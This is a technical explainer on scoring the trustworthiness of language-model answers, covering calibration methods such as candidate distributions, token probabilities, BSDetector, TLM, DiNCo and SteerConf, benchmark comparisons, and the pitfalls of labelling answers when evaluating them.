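If the model gives two birth years 60% each, the total is 1.2 and each year's score falls to 0.5. If it gives ten years 60% each, each scores 0.1. The 1 in the formula prevents the division from raising a score when the total is low. The full method also uses an entailment model to give less weight to alternatives that repeat each other or don't contradict the answer. In a test on 1,000 trivia questions with ten candidate answers each, the total was higher on average when the model's answer was wrong, which is consistent with the explanation.

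Scoring each rival answer separately requires a model call for each one. Wang and colleagues get a similar effect in one reply by asking for the whole distribution: "List the possible answers with a probability for each, include 'none of the above', and make the probabilities add up to 1." For the dartboard, a model might reply "18: 0.45, 16: 0.35, 20: 0.10, none of the above: 0.10". The trust layer then shows 18 with a score of 0.45. Because the probabilities must add up to 1, giving 16 a probability of 0.35 leaves at most 0.65 for 18. Tian and colleagues, who asked for two or four guesses without requiring the probabilities to add up to 1, compare this approach to a finding in psychology that people become less overconfident when they consider alternatives first.

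This reduced GPT-4.1's calibration error on the multiple-choice questions from 0.263 to 0.136 and raised its AUROC from 0.648 to 0.760. On open-ended questions, the error fell from 0.277 to 0.100. For Qwen3-4B on open-ended questions, removing either part of the instruction increased the error, from 0.331 with the full prompt to 0.435 without the fixed total and 0.501 without "none of the above". Rescaling the numbers afterwards in software lowered this model's calibration error a little further but made the ranking worse.

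However, models don't always pick "none of the above" when the right answer is missing. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026) tested several models on lists with no correct choice. When the remaining choices were unrelated to the question, the models picked "none of the above" at least 93% of the time. When the choices were plausible but wrong, the rate was 79% to 88% on general-knowledge questions but only 7% to 37% on ECtHR, a set of human rights cases. In a legal trust layer, a low probability for "none of the above" therefore doesn't guarantee that the right answer is on the list.

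Of the self-evaluation formats, a probability distribution over candidate answers is the best default for short factual questions on a text-only interface. It suits mathematics poorly, because a model works towards one result and has no natural list of alternatives. On olympiad problems, Qwen3-4B's accuracy was 73% when it stated a plain confidence percentage and 67% when it gave a distribution, and its AUROC fell from 0.741 to 0.653. Outside mathematics, the format typically fails when the model lists weak alternatives and leaves most of the probability on a wrong answer.

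### The probability of the answer's own words

The other cheap signal needs no question about the answer at all. The probability of the exact text penalizes long answers, because every extra token lowers the product. The usual remedy is to average the logarithms. For an answer $y$ with $N$ tokens, the length-normalized log-probability is

$$\ell(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \ln p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

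where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before $y_t$. Its exponential, $e^{\ell}$, lies between 0 and 1 and is a kind of average probability per token.

Suppose the answer is "It is 18", with one token per word. The table shows two invented models that write it.

| | "It" | "is" | "18" | $\ell$ | $e^{\ell}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsettled wording | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.95 | −0.44 | 0.65 |
| Unsettled number | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.30 | −0.44 | 0.65 |

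The first model nearly always gives 18 but could have opened the sentence in several ways. The second usually opens the sentence the same way but gives 18 less than a third of the time. Both get the same score, although only the second should worry an operator. Averaging also makes this problem harder to detect in longer answers. If the second model wrote a ten-token sentence with nine tokens at 0.95 and the number still at 0.30, its score would rise to 0.85.

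Scoring only the tokens that state the answer avoids much of this problem, giving 0.95 for the first model and 0.30 for the second. Asking for a bare number or a multiple-choice letter has the same effect. The probabilities of the answer tokens are less informative when a model reasons first. Once the reasoning reaches 18, the model will usually give "18" a probability close to 1 in the final answer, even if another run would have reached 16.

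Token probability is the right choice for large volumes of short answers, such as category labels or fields read off a form, because it needs no extra calls. It can also be much better calibrated than a percentage the model states. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Gemma 3 4B got only 16% of one set of questions right, and its calibration error was 0.50 for token probabilities and 0.78 for stated confidence. On easier tasks the gap was usually small, and either method could have the lower error. Token probability typically fails by giving a good score to a fluent paragraph with one wrong name.

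### What a closed interface allows

The signals that a trust layer can use depend on whether the provider returns token probabilities or only text. The table shows what each signal requires.

| Signal | What the provider must return | Extra calls per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Stated percentage | Text | 0 or 1 |
| Verdict | Text | 1 |
| P(True) | Token probabilities | 1 |
| P(True), estimated | Text | About 10 |
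| Distribution over candidates | Text | 0 or 1 |
| Log-probability of the answer | Token probabilities | 0 |

One can estimate P(True) by asking the model for its verdict about ten times and counting how often it replies "True", as Tian and colleagues did. With ten replies, the score can only take eleven values. Repeated sampling is not a practical way to estimate the log-probability of a long answer, because the exact same text may never come up twice. Methods that read or adjust a model's internal state require its weights, so only the developer can use them unless the model is open.

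### What later training does to calibration

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict the next token in a large body of text, then train it further to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. In 2023 OpenAI reported that this later training had made GPT-4's probabilities less well calibrated, and Tian and colleagues saw the same in Llama-2-70B. Pretraining rewards a model for matching how often each continuation occurs, but the later training rewards it for producing the preferred answer, which pushes that answer's probability towards 1.

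Kadavath and colleagues found that raising the temperature undid much of the damage in their own models. Recalculating the probabilities at a temperature of 2.5 changes 0.90 and 0.10 for two options to 0.71 and 0.29. They warned that more intensive training might cause distortions that no single temperature can fix.

The effect persists in newer models. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of six models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families on multiple-choice questions. Instruction tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points on average, but it also raised the calibration error by 0.131. Using the chat format added another 0.027 to the error. The worst case was Gemma 3 4B, whose calibration error rose from 0.06 to 0.42.

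Studies disagree on whether reasoning makes a model's stated confidence more accurate. Tian and colleagues found that asking ChatGPT to reason step by step did not help. Wang and colleagues cite several studies from 2025 in which reasoning did help. But in their own tests, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3 were still clearly overconfident when asked simply to state a percentage, even though they could reason first. Reasoning seems to help most when the prompt makes the model consider other answers.

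Ordinary training on problems with known answers gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as knowledge. A newer method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, also scores the stated confidence. If $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $c$ is the stated confidence, the reward is

$$r = y - (c - y)^2$$

The penalty for a wrong answer is 0.81 at a confidence of 0.9 but only 0.01 at a confidence of 0.1. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is highest when $c = p$, and equals $p^2$ there. The model therefore does best by stating the true probability and, because $p^2$ rises with $p$, by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

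Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B this way. On open-ended questions, the calibration error of its stated percentages fell from 0.630 to 0.254, and that of its distributions fell from 0.331 to 0.093. Accuracy was about the same as with ordinary rewards. The gains were smaller on multiple-choice questions, where the error of the stated percentages fell from 0.425 to 0.318. The result is promising for developers, but an operator who rents a closed model can't apply the method and has to measure the effect of the provider's training.

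### Where uncertainty shows inside a model

A trust layer sees only the end of a long computation. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, asked how much information about correctness is available at four points along the way:

- the updates that individual components of the network make
- the hidden state, the list of numbers to which those updates add up
- the token probabilities, which the model computes from the hidden state
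- the meanings of the answers

Each stage follows from the one before, so information can be lost between stages but not added. Agreement scores and stated confidence work with meanings. P(True) also concerns meaning, though it uses a token probability to estimate whether the meaning of the answer is correct.

Liang and colleagues trained small classifiers to predict whether an answer was right, first using only the meanings of twenty samples, then adding information from each earlier stage. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on trivia questions, the AUROC was 0.871 from meanings alone, 0.884 with token probabilities, 0.908 with the hidden state and 0.910 with the component updates. On multiple-choice questions, it rose only from 0.796 to 0.807. The classifiers learned from labelled answers, so these figures are closer to an upper limit than to what a score that doesn't use labels would achieve.

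Little was lost in going from token probabilities to meanings, and differences in phrasing within one meaning were only weakly related to correctness. This supports removing variation in wording from a score. The hidden state helped most with errors that the model made with high confidence. In one example, a very small model gave the same wrong answer to a maths question in every sample, but its hidden state still resembled those of uncertain cases. A trust layer around a closed model would have no access to the hidden state.

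## Combining the signals, and how the methods compare

A trust layer can combine agreement with self-evaluation because the two signals fail in different ways. Agreement misses a wrong answer that appears in every sample, while self-evaluation accepts too many plausible answers. Combining them helps if one signal tends to be low when the other is wrongly high.

### BSDetector

*Quantifying Uncertainty in Answers from Any Language Model and Enhancing Their Trustworthiness* (Chen and Mueller, 2023) introduced BSDetector, a combined score that works with any model that returns text.

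The base model first answers the question at a temperature of zero. It then answers five more times at a temperature of 1.0, with a prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning. BSDetector compares each of the five answers with the original in two ways. An entailment model estimates the probability that the two answers contradict each other, once in each order, and the agreement $s_i$ is 1 minus the average of those two probabilities. The exact match $r_i$ is 1 if the answers are identical and 0 otherwise. Each comparison answer then gets

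$$o_i = 0.8\,s_i + 0.2\,r_i$$

The average of the five values is the observed consistency, $O$. Chen and Mueller added the exact match because entailment models can be unreliable on one-word answers. Measuring contradiction also avoids the false alarm about the launch of BSkyB's digital service, since "1998" does not contradict "1 October 1998".

BSDetector then asks the base model two follow-up questions. One asks whether the proposed answer is correct, incorrect or uncertain, and the other asks whether the model is really sure and tells it to choose again. The average of the two verdicts, each scored 1, 0.5 or 0, is the self-evaluation, $S$. The final score is

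$$C = 0.7\,O + 0.3\,S$$

Suppose the original dartboard answer is 18 and the five comparison answers are as follows.

| Comparison answer | Agreement $s_i$ | Exact match $r_i$ | $0.8s_i + 0.2r_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.92 |
| 18 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.92 |
| 16 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.16 |
| 18 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.92 |
| 20 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.08 |

The observed consistency is 0.60. If the model replies "correct" to one follow-up question and "not sure" to the other, the self-evaluation is 0.75. The final score is then $0.7 \times 0.60 + 0.3 \times 0.75 = 0.645$.

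Chen and Mueller included self-evaluation partly to catch wrong answers that the model gives every time, but it has too little weight to do this well. If all five comparison answers match the original, $O$ is close to 1, and the final score stays near 0.7 even if the model calls its answer incorrect twice. An answer with a consistency of 0.60 that the model calls correct twice gets 0.72. The weights were the same in all the experiments, and an operator with labelled answers could probably find better ones. The paper's advice on adjusting them is backwards. It recommends raising the 0.7 weight on $O$ when self-evaluation is trustworthy, which would give self-evaluation less weight.

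The table shows AUROC for GPT-3.5 Turbo on four sets of questions. The "agreement only" column leaves out self-evaluation, exact matching and the step-by-step prompt.

| Questions | Agreement only | Self-evaluation only | BSDetector without step-by-step prompt | BSDetector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 0.660 | 0.831 | 0.837 | 0.951 |
| SVAMP (simpler maths) | 0.671 | 0.839 | 0.882 | 0.927 |
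| CommonsenseQA (multiple choice) | 0.583 | 0.506 | 0.665 | 0.769 |
| TriviaQA | 0.689 | 0.655 | 0.792 | 0.817 |

The combination beat both of its parts on every set, but a good deal of its lead came from the step-by-step prompt. The original answers came from an ordinary prompt, with which GPT-3.5 Turbo got only 47% of the GSM8K questions right. On maths, BSDetector was therefore partly checking an answer against others that had been reasoned through more carefully. I expect much of that advantage to disappear when the model already reasons before giving its original answer, as many newer models do.

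The entailment model was a poor choice for the multiple-choice questions. Replacing BSDetector's similarity measure with simple word overlap raised the AUROC from 0.769 to 0.857 on CommonsenseQA but lowered it from 0.817 to 0.650 on trivia. An operator should give exact matching much more weight when the answers are letters or labels.

BSDetector makes eight calls to the base model when it uses five comparison answers. Using ten comparison answers instead of five raised the AUROC by 0.033 on CommonsenseQA and by about 0.01 on the two maths sets, and made almost no difference on trivia.

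### A commercial version

Cleanlab, the company where Mueller worked, sold a related product called the Trustworthy Language Model (TLM). TLM produced the dartboard score of 0.379. Athalye and colleagues explain that it calls the base model several times to assess candidate answers, check whether they agree in meaning and compute "probabilistic measures". With some settings, TLM also returns the highest-scoring of several answers, which can improve accuracy.

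The company published these AUROC figures in 2024, using GPT-4 and later GPT-4o as the base model.

| Questions | Token probability, GPT-4 | Self-evaluation, GPT-4 | TLM, GPT-4 | TLM, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.704 | 0.623 | 0.812 | 0.817 |
| ARC (school science) | 0.755 | 0.659 | 0.861 | 0.850 |
| SVAMP | 0.943 | 0.793 | 0.973 | 0.788 |
| GSM8K | 0.883 | 0.868 | 0.994 | 0.659 |
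| Diagnosis from symptoms | 0.614 | 0.654 | 0.711 | 0.722 |

These are a vendor's tests of its own product on models that are now old. They compared TLM, which makes several extra calls, with token probability and self-evaluation, which need at most one. Neither test included a plain agreement score, so the figures don't show whether TLM was better than simply sampling the model five or ten times and checking how often the answers agree.

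The drop on GSM8K, from 0.994 to 0.659, shows that a score may not work equally well on a new base model. GPT-4 got only 46.5% of those questions right in Cleanlab's test. GPT-4o did much better, and its remaining errors were evidently harder to detect. *Automatically detecting LLM hallucinations with models like GPT-4o and Claude* (Goh, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports a higher AUROC for token probability (0.730) than for TLM (0.722) on diagnosis questions with GPT-4o, even though it concludes that TLM beat both alternatives on every dataset and model.

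The product's future is unclear. In January 2026 Handshake, a recruitment platform that also supplies training data to AI companies, bought Cleanlab. Northcutt (2026), in *Letter from the CEO*, wrote that the combined team's "singular focus" was producing data to train frontier models and did not mention TLM. TechCrunch's *AI data labeler Handshake buys Cleanlab, an acquisition target of multiple others* described the deal as mainly a way to hire nine Cleanlab employees.

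A month earlier, Cleanlab had created a public code repository, Cleanlab's *Trustworthy Language Model (TLM)* (2025), which cites the BSDetector paper and has a licence that lets anyone use and modify the software. The company's help page, Cleanlab's *Trustworthy Language Model (TLM)*, still advertised the hosted service in August 2026. A new user should confirm that the service is running and supported before relying on it. The open code is a safer starting point, although someone would have to maintain it.

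### Does the combination detect missing knowledge?

Athalye and colleagues claim that TLM captures both missing knowledge (epistemic uncertainty) and ambiguity (aleatoric uncertainty), but this claim is hard to defend under the usual mathematical definition.

Training could have produced many slightly different models, all consistent with the same data. Where the data say little about a question, those models may disagree. If $\theta$ stands for a model's parameters, the total uncertainty about an answer $y$ to a question $x$ is

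$$H(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[H(y \mid x,\theta)\big] + I(y;\theta \mid x)$$

Here $H(y \mid x)$ is the entropy after averaging the predictions of all the plausible models. The expectation is the average spread of answers within each model, which is the aleatoric uncertainty. The last term measures how much the models' predictions differ, which is the epistemic uncertainty.

Suppose only two models are plausible. If each gives 16 half the time and 18 half the time, the total entropy is 0.69, all of it within the models. If one always gives 16 and the other always gives 18, the total is still 0.69, but all of it comes from disagreement between them. A trust layer has access to only one model, so in the second case it might get 18 in all ten samples and measure an entropy of zero.

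TLM takes all its samples, reflections and probabilities from one fixed model, so it can't measure that disagreement directly. Wang and Zhang likewise say that sampling one question repeatedly mainly measures aleatoric uncertainty. They argue that changing the prompt adds some epistemic information, because it shows how sensitive the model is to small changes in the input. Follow-up questions may help for a similar reason, but they can still fail if the model confidently repeats the same false claim under every prompt.

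Cleanlab's results also contradict its view that the simpler scores capture only ambiguity. A score that captured only ambiguity would have had an AUROC near 0.5 on test questions with a single correct answer. Token probability reached 0.704 on trivia and 0.943 on SVAMP, so it must have picked up missing knowledge or faulty reasoning. TLM probably detected more of these cases than either simple score did.

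Comparing the base model with a different model would provide some of the missing information. Wang and Zhang cite research in which even a weaker second model helped, though this check relies on more than the base model's own behaviour.

### Two newer combinations

DiNCo, short for "distractor-normalized coherence", is the full version of Wang and Stengel-Eskin's method for comparing an answer with its rivals. It gives equal weight to agreement and to the normalized confidence:

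$$C_{\text{DiNCo}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,C_{\text{agreement}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,C_{\text{norm}}$$

Suppose the model gives 18 a confidence of 0.8, 16 a confidence of 0.7 and 20 a confidence of 0.3. The total is 1.8, so the normalized confidence in 18 is $0.8/1.8$, or 0.44. If the agreement score is 0.60, the final score is 0.52.

If the rivals include both "16" and "sixteen", the entailment model gives each about half its normal weight, so together they count as roughly one rival. "Eighteen" would get almost no weight as a rival to "18", because the two do not contradict each other.

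SteerConf asks the same question with several prompts that push the model towards caution or confidence. Each reply contains an answer and a confidence. The score multiplies three numbers:

$$C_{\text{SteerConf}} = \mu \times \frac{1}{1 + \sigma/\mu} \times \kappa_{\text{ans}}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the confidence, and $\kappa_{\text{ans}}$ is the share of replies that give the most common answer. The middle factor is 1 if the confidence never changes, and it falls as the confidence varies more.

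If five prompts produce confidences of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, the mean is 0.70 and the standard deviation is 0.14, which makes the middle factor 0.83. If three of the five answers are 18, the score is $0.70 \times 0.83 \times 0.6$, or 0.35. SteerConf multiplies its signals, so one low signal is enough to make the score low. In BSDetector's weighted average, strong agreement can make up for a poor self-evaluation.

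### A comparison of 24 methods

Wang and Zhang's June 2026 comparison is the best current test of these methods because it ran them all under similar conditions. It covered 24 methods and four models, with 500 questions from each dataset. Three datasets had open-ended questions: trivia, questions that require combining several facts, and questions in a conversation about a passage. The base models reasoned step by step by default, and GPT-5.1 judged whether their open-ended answers matched the reference answers.

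The comparison also tested averaged self-reports. The model answers the question five times, stating its confidence each time, and the software groups the answers by meaning and averages the confidence for each group. Suppose the replies are 18 (90%), 18 (80%), 16 (70%), 18 (90%) and 20 (60%). If replies with a different answer count as zero, the score for 18 is $(0.9 + 0.8 + 0.9)/5$, or 0.52, which reflects agreement among the replies as well as stated confidence.

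The table gives average AUROC on the open-ended questions. The last two columns, averaged from the results for each dataset, show how much the ranking depends on the model.

| Method | All four models | Qwen3-30B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.761 | 0.779 | 0.717 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.783 | 0.789 | 0.750 |
| Stated percentage, one reply | 0.722 | 0.665 | 0.766 |
| Stated percentage, averaged | 0.808 | 0.807 | 0.791 |
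| Two guesses with confidences, averaged | 0.820 | 0.816 | 0.831 |
| Distribution over candidates, one reply | 0.771 | 0.750 | 0.817 |
| Distribution over candidates, averaged | 0.825 | 0.829 | 0.809 |
| BSDetector | 0.776 | 0.778 | 0.749 |
| DiNCo | 0.817 | 0.811 | 0.803 |
| SteerConf | 0.826 | 0.846 | 0.795 |

Overall, agreement scores averaged about 0.76 to 0.78, single self-reports 0.70 to 0.77, and averaged self-reports 0.79 to 0.83. SteerConf had the highest average, but its lead over the averaged distribution was only 0.001. Differences of about 0.01 mean little here. GPT-5-mini got about 95% of the conversational questions right, leaving roughly 25 wrong answers, so chance could easily shift the AUROC on that set by 0.05.

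BSDetector did slightly worse than SelfCheckGPT, which uses agreement alone. This is probably because BSDetector's self-evaluation has so few possible values. If a model rates nearly every answer correct, self-evaluation adds 0.3 to nearly every score and leaves their order unchanged. DiNCo and the distribution prompt make the model compare its answer with others, which seems to produce a more useful signal than having it judge one answer alone.

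A single distribution from GPT-5-mini scored 0.817, well above SelfCheckGPT, which needs six calls. GPT-5-mini's varied wording may have lowered SelfCheckGPT's score. For the other three models, averaging five distributions was clearly better than using one.

More elaborate methods did not do better. One, Collab, used five agents to propose answers and five more to deliberate, and averaged 0.787. Wang and Zhang suspect that the majority sometimes led the minority to abandon a correct answer. A method that compared the individual steps of the model's reasoning averaged only 0.698, possibly because two sound arguments can reach the same conclusion through different steps.

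The ranking changed on multiple-choice questions about popular misconceptions. Semantic entropy fell to 0.692 and SteerConf to 0.765, while the averaged distribution reached 0.844. The best method, T3, scored 0.858. It prompts the model to write a case for every option, then shows it all the cases together and prompts it for probabilities. UF Calibration scored 0.856. It combines the spread of the sampled answers with a test of whether the model keeps its choice when that option is replaced with "all other options are wrong".

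The averaged distribution was also better calibrated, with an average calibration error of 0.086 on open-ended questions, compared with 0.127 for DiNCo, 0.162 for SteerConf and 0.173 for BSDetector. SteerConf was badly underconfident with GPT-5-mini, which reacted too strongly to the most cautious prompt. GPT-5-mini's answers to the conversational questions were 96% correct, but SteerConf's scores for them must have averaged only about 0.52. A threshold of 0.7 that worked for another model could have flagged most of those correct answers.

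### Other kinds of task

Wang and Zhang tested only question answering. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detectors on 17 datasets that also included summaries, code and tool use. The full test used four Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The table shows the AUROC, averaged over those models, for four methods that need no labelled data. Token probability is averaged over the whole answer.

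| Task | Stated confidence | SelfCheckGPT | Token probability | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Answers from retrieved documents | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Summaries | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| School maths | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Science problems | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Code | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| Tool use | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
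| Multilingual multiple choice | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.55 |

No method was best on every task. P(True) did best on question answering, maths, science and code, but was barely better than chance on multilingual questions. Token probability did best on tool use, perhaps because a tool call's fixed format leaves little room for harmless variation in wording. All four methods did poorly on summaries. Stated confidence was generally weak, but the test used small models and did not include averaged self-reports, DiNCo or SteerConf.

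The best detectors with access to hidden states did better on some tasks. SAPLMA, a classifier trained on labelled examples, averaged 0.89 on tool use. But several methods with access to a model's internals did worse than token probability. Li and colleagues also found that methods that generate repeated answers always took more computation, while their advantage depended on the task.

There are two reasons to be cautious about the benchmark. First, GPT-4o-mini labelled the answers as correct or hallucinated even for code, where running the programs would have been a stronger check. Second, none of the hundreds of figures in the main results is below 0.50, although many are just above it. Uncertainty scores with no real signal should produce figures on both sides of 0.50, so the evaluation may have reversed scores that ranked answers backwards. If so, some of the weakest results are worse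 than they look, because an operator without labelled data wouldn't know which scores to reverse.

### Choosing a method

For short factual questions and a text-only interface, the distribution over candidates is the best method to try first. It needs only one reply and did about as well as agreement scores that need six calls. If mistakes would be serious, asking five times and averaging is worth the extra calls for most models. Wang and Zhang saw no steady improvement from further replies, so there is little reason to ask for ten. SteerConf is a reasonable alternative for small Qwen models if the operator sets a separate threshold for each model.

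The distribution prompt also suits multiple-choice questions, and T3 may be worth the extra calls when every option deserves serious consideration. SelfCheckGPT is useful for long texts because it shows which sentences are doubtful. If the provider returns token probabilities, P(True) is a good first choice for maths, and token probability is a good first choice for tool calls. Code should be tested wherever possible.

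BSDetector is still a clear example of how to combine signals, but newer results give little reason to choose it as the default. Many of the scores can be computed from the same outputs, so an operator can save the samples and token probabilities from one trial run and use them to compare several methods. Li and colleagues built their benchmark this way. Self-evaluation prompts need separate calls, but the operator can run them on the same questions.

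## Testing a score against known answers

To compare trust scores, a tester asks the base model questions with known answers, labels each reply right or wrong, and checks whether the right replies got higher scores. The calculations are simple, but mistakes in the labels can make a useless score look good.

### Choosing the questions

The questions should resemble those real users will ask, and the test should use the same model, prompt and temperature as the live system. Questions used to choose a method or set its weights have to stay out of the final test, because a score tuned on certain questions will look better on them than on others.

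The test also needs enough wrong answers, which are hard to collect from a good model. Wang and Zhang, for example, had only about 25 from GPT-5-mini on one set of questions. A tester can get more by picking questions where errors are likely. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* for TRIVIA+, a test in which models answer questions from supplied documents. They kept questions where a large model's answer shared very few words with the reference answer, and 35% of the answers in the finished set contained hallucinations. Choosing questions this way saves labelling work, but the 35% doesn't show how often the models make mistakes in ordinary use.

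Asking a model to make up wrong answers is a worse shortcut, because invented errors are much easier to detect than natural ones. Chen and colleagues trained a classifier on each of several test sets and measured its F1, which combines precision and recall into one number with a maximum of 1. It reached 0.996 on HaluEval, a set whose wrong answers GPT-3.5 had written on request. On two sets of natural errors it reached only 0.66 and 0.67. (HaluEval also has a larger share of wrong answers, which makes a high F1 easier to get.)

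### Deciding what counts as correct

Exact matching is the best way to label answers with a single correct form, and unit tests can label programs. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) extended this to long answers by generating tasks that a program can solve exactly, such as multiplying two matrices. An entry of −135 is then marked wrong if the correct value is 135, even though the two look similar.

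Most answers are sentences, so someone has to judge whether they match the reference. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, had four people label each of 450 answers. The labelers had to compare each answer with the reference, ignore their own knowledge, and accept extra detail unless it contradicted the reference. Rules like these make the labels more consistent, but an outdated reference answer then produces a wrong label.

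People make mistakes too, especially with long documents. Individual annotators for TRIVIA+ were right about 77% of the time, and when two agreed, they were right 89% of the time. Chen and colleagues therefore started with two people per sentence and, if there was no clear majority, added two more at a time, up to six.

The cheapest way to grade sentence-length answers is to give a model judge the question, the reference answer and the base model's answer, and have it return a verdict. This is easier than detecting errors without a reference, but the verdicts vary with the choice of judge and the wording of the prompt. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) found that relying on a single judge could add a standard deviation of up to 0.04 to a measured AUROC, which is as large as many of the differences between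 methods. Computing the AUROC separately with each of four judges and averaging the results roughly halved this added deviation. Using more than about ten judges brought little further improvement.

The judge should also be independent of the detector. Chen and colleagues tested a detector that was a language model given the same prompt that had produced a set of automatic labels, plus three examples. Its F1 was 0.929 against those labels but 0.692 against human-checked labels. Only about 75% of the automatic labels were right, and the detector's answers counted as correct when they repeated the labels' mistakes. This problem can arise by accident in UQLM, a package from CVS Health. Bouchard and colleagues explain that when an operator tunes the weights of a combined score, the base model grades its own answers unless the operator supplies another grader.

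### Refusals and partly right answers

A reply such as "I don't know" is neither a correct answer nor a hallucination, and studies differ in how they count it. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), a critique of hallucination benchmarks, counts refusals as hallucinations, while Li and colleagues leave them out.

Counting refusals as wrong answers makes a detector look better at catching errors than it is, because refusals are easy to spot. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) tested seven detectors based on uncertainty. On a scale where higher means more suspicious, replies that admitted uncertainty averaged 0.61, and confident errors averaged between 0.43 and 0.54. Suppose a score has an AUROC of 0.70 on real answers. If half of the "wrong" group consists of refusals that the score always ranks as most suspicious, its AUROC rises to 0.85, although it is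 no better at catching errors. Kim and colleagues recommend reporting refusals separately. This also suits operators, because their users can already see when the model did not answer.

Testers need to write down a rule for labelling partly right answers before they look at any scores. "It's either 16 or 18" could count as wrong, as half right, or as a separate category. For longer answers, Chen and colleagues labelled every sentence and gave the whole answer the label of its worst sentence. This is sensible if any error matters, but it makes long answers more likely to count as wrong. If each sentence has a 5% chance of containing an error, a ten-sentence answer will be wrong about 40% of the time. Where possible, it's better to score and label the sentences separately.

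### Labels from word overlap

Many studies counted the words that an answer shares with the reference instead of using human or model judges. A common measure, ROUGE-L, finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed. The usual version divides the number of words in this series by the number in each text, then takes the harmonic mean of the two fractions. Answers that score above a threshold, often 0.3, count as right.

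Suppose the reference is "16" and the model answers "The number opposite 4 on a standard dartboard is 16". One of the answer's ten words matches, so the fractions are 0.1 and 1, the combined value is 0.18, and the correct answer counts as wrong. If the reference is instead "The number opposite 4 is 16", the wrong answer "The number opposite 4 is 18" matches five words out of six, so it gets 0.83 and counts as right.

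*The Illusion of Progress* compared such labels with human ones. Three people labelled 200 answers Mistral-7B gave to real Google questions. They agreed with 40% of the "wrong" labels from ROUGE-L and 74% of those from GPT-4o-mini as a judge. Both methods caught 96% of the answers that the people considered wrong. The sample was chosen to include many cases where the two methods disagreed, so both would probably do better on ordinary answers.

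The choice of labels affected the detectors' measured performance. On the Google questions, perplexity, a score based on average token probability, had an AUROC of 0.852 with ROUGE-L labels and 0.584 with the judge's labels. The paper reports this as a 45.9% drop because it divides the difference by the lower figure. Dividing by the higher figure, as is usual, gives 31%. The AUROC of semantic entropy fell less, from 0.836 to 0.729.

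Labeling answers by word overlap can also make a score look less accurate. For Llama 3.1 8B, semantic entropy averaged 0.751 with ROUGE-L labels and 0.760 with the judge's labels over three sets of questions. The size and direction of the error depended on the model, so no fixed correction can repair the older results.

### Random errors and shared errors

Some label errors are random, in the sense that they have nothing to do with the score. If each label has a probability $p$ of being wrong, and right and wrong answers are equally common, Ielanskyi and colleagues show that

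$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{measured}} = (1-2p)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{true}} + p$$

If 10% of the labels are wrong, a true AUROC of 0.80 is measured as 0.74. The drop is larger when the base model is usually right. If it answers 950 of 1,000 questions correctly and 5% of the labels are wrong, about 48 right answers are labeled "wrong", along with about 48 answers that really are wrong. Half of the "wrong" group is therefore right, and a true AUROC of 0.80 is measured as about 0.65.

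Random errors in the labels pull every method's AUROC towards 0.5, so they make a test less sensitive but don't favour one method over another. Errors are more harmful when something affects both the labels and the uncertainty score. Santilli and colleagues proved that this shared bias can raise or lower each method's AUROC by a different amount, and so change how the methods rank.

Answer length is the clearest example of a factor that can affect both the score and the correctness label. The probability of an exact text falls as the text gets longer, and its ROUGE-L value usually falls too when the reference is short. Suppose a model gives 50 short answers and 50 long ones, and 60% of each group are right. Length is then unrelated to correctness, so a score that only ranks short answers above long ones has a true AUROC of 0.5. But if word overlap is used to label the answers, and it labels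 the short ones correctly but marks every long one wrong, 30 answers are labeled right and 70 wrong. Measured against those labels, the same score has an AUROC of 0.86.

Santilli and colleagues tested for this effect using eight scores, seven labelling methods, four models and four sets of questions. Counting the tokens or characters in an answer was competitive with real scores when the labels came from word overlap or embeddings, but came last when they came from model judges. The model judges also agreed best with the human labels. Word-overlap labels depended heavily on the threshold, which ranged from 0.1 to 1.0 in published studies.

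*The Illusion of Progress* demonstrates this more directly by repeating the sentences in Mistral's answers, which adds length but no information. With four repetitions, the AUROC on the Google questions, measured with ROUGE-L labels, rose from 0.852 to 0.964.

By choosing the labels, a developer can also favour one score over others, deliberately or not. Ielanskyi and colleagues picked the most favourable labelling method for each score. One score, the lowest token probability in an answer, then ranked among the top three half the time, up from an eighth of the time.

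Length is probably not the only shared bias. An unusual word can lower an answer's token probability and also reduce the answer's overlap with the reference. A model that acts as both judge and self-evaluator may accept the same wrong answers in both roles. A tester can rarely rule out every such factor, but can label a few hundred answers by hand and check whether the conclusions hold on those labels.

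### Ten answers and their AUROC

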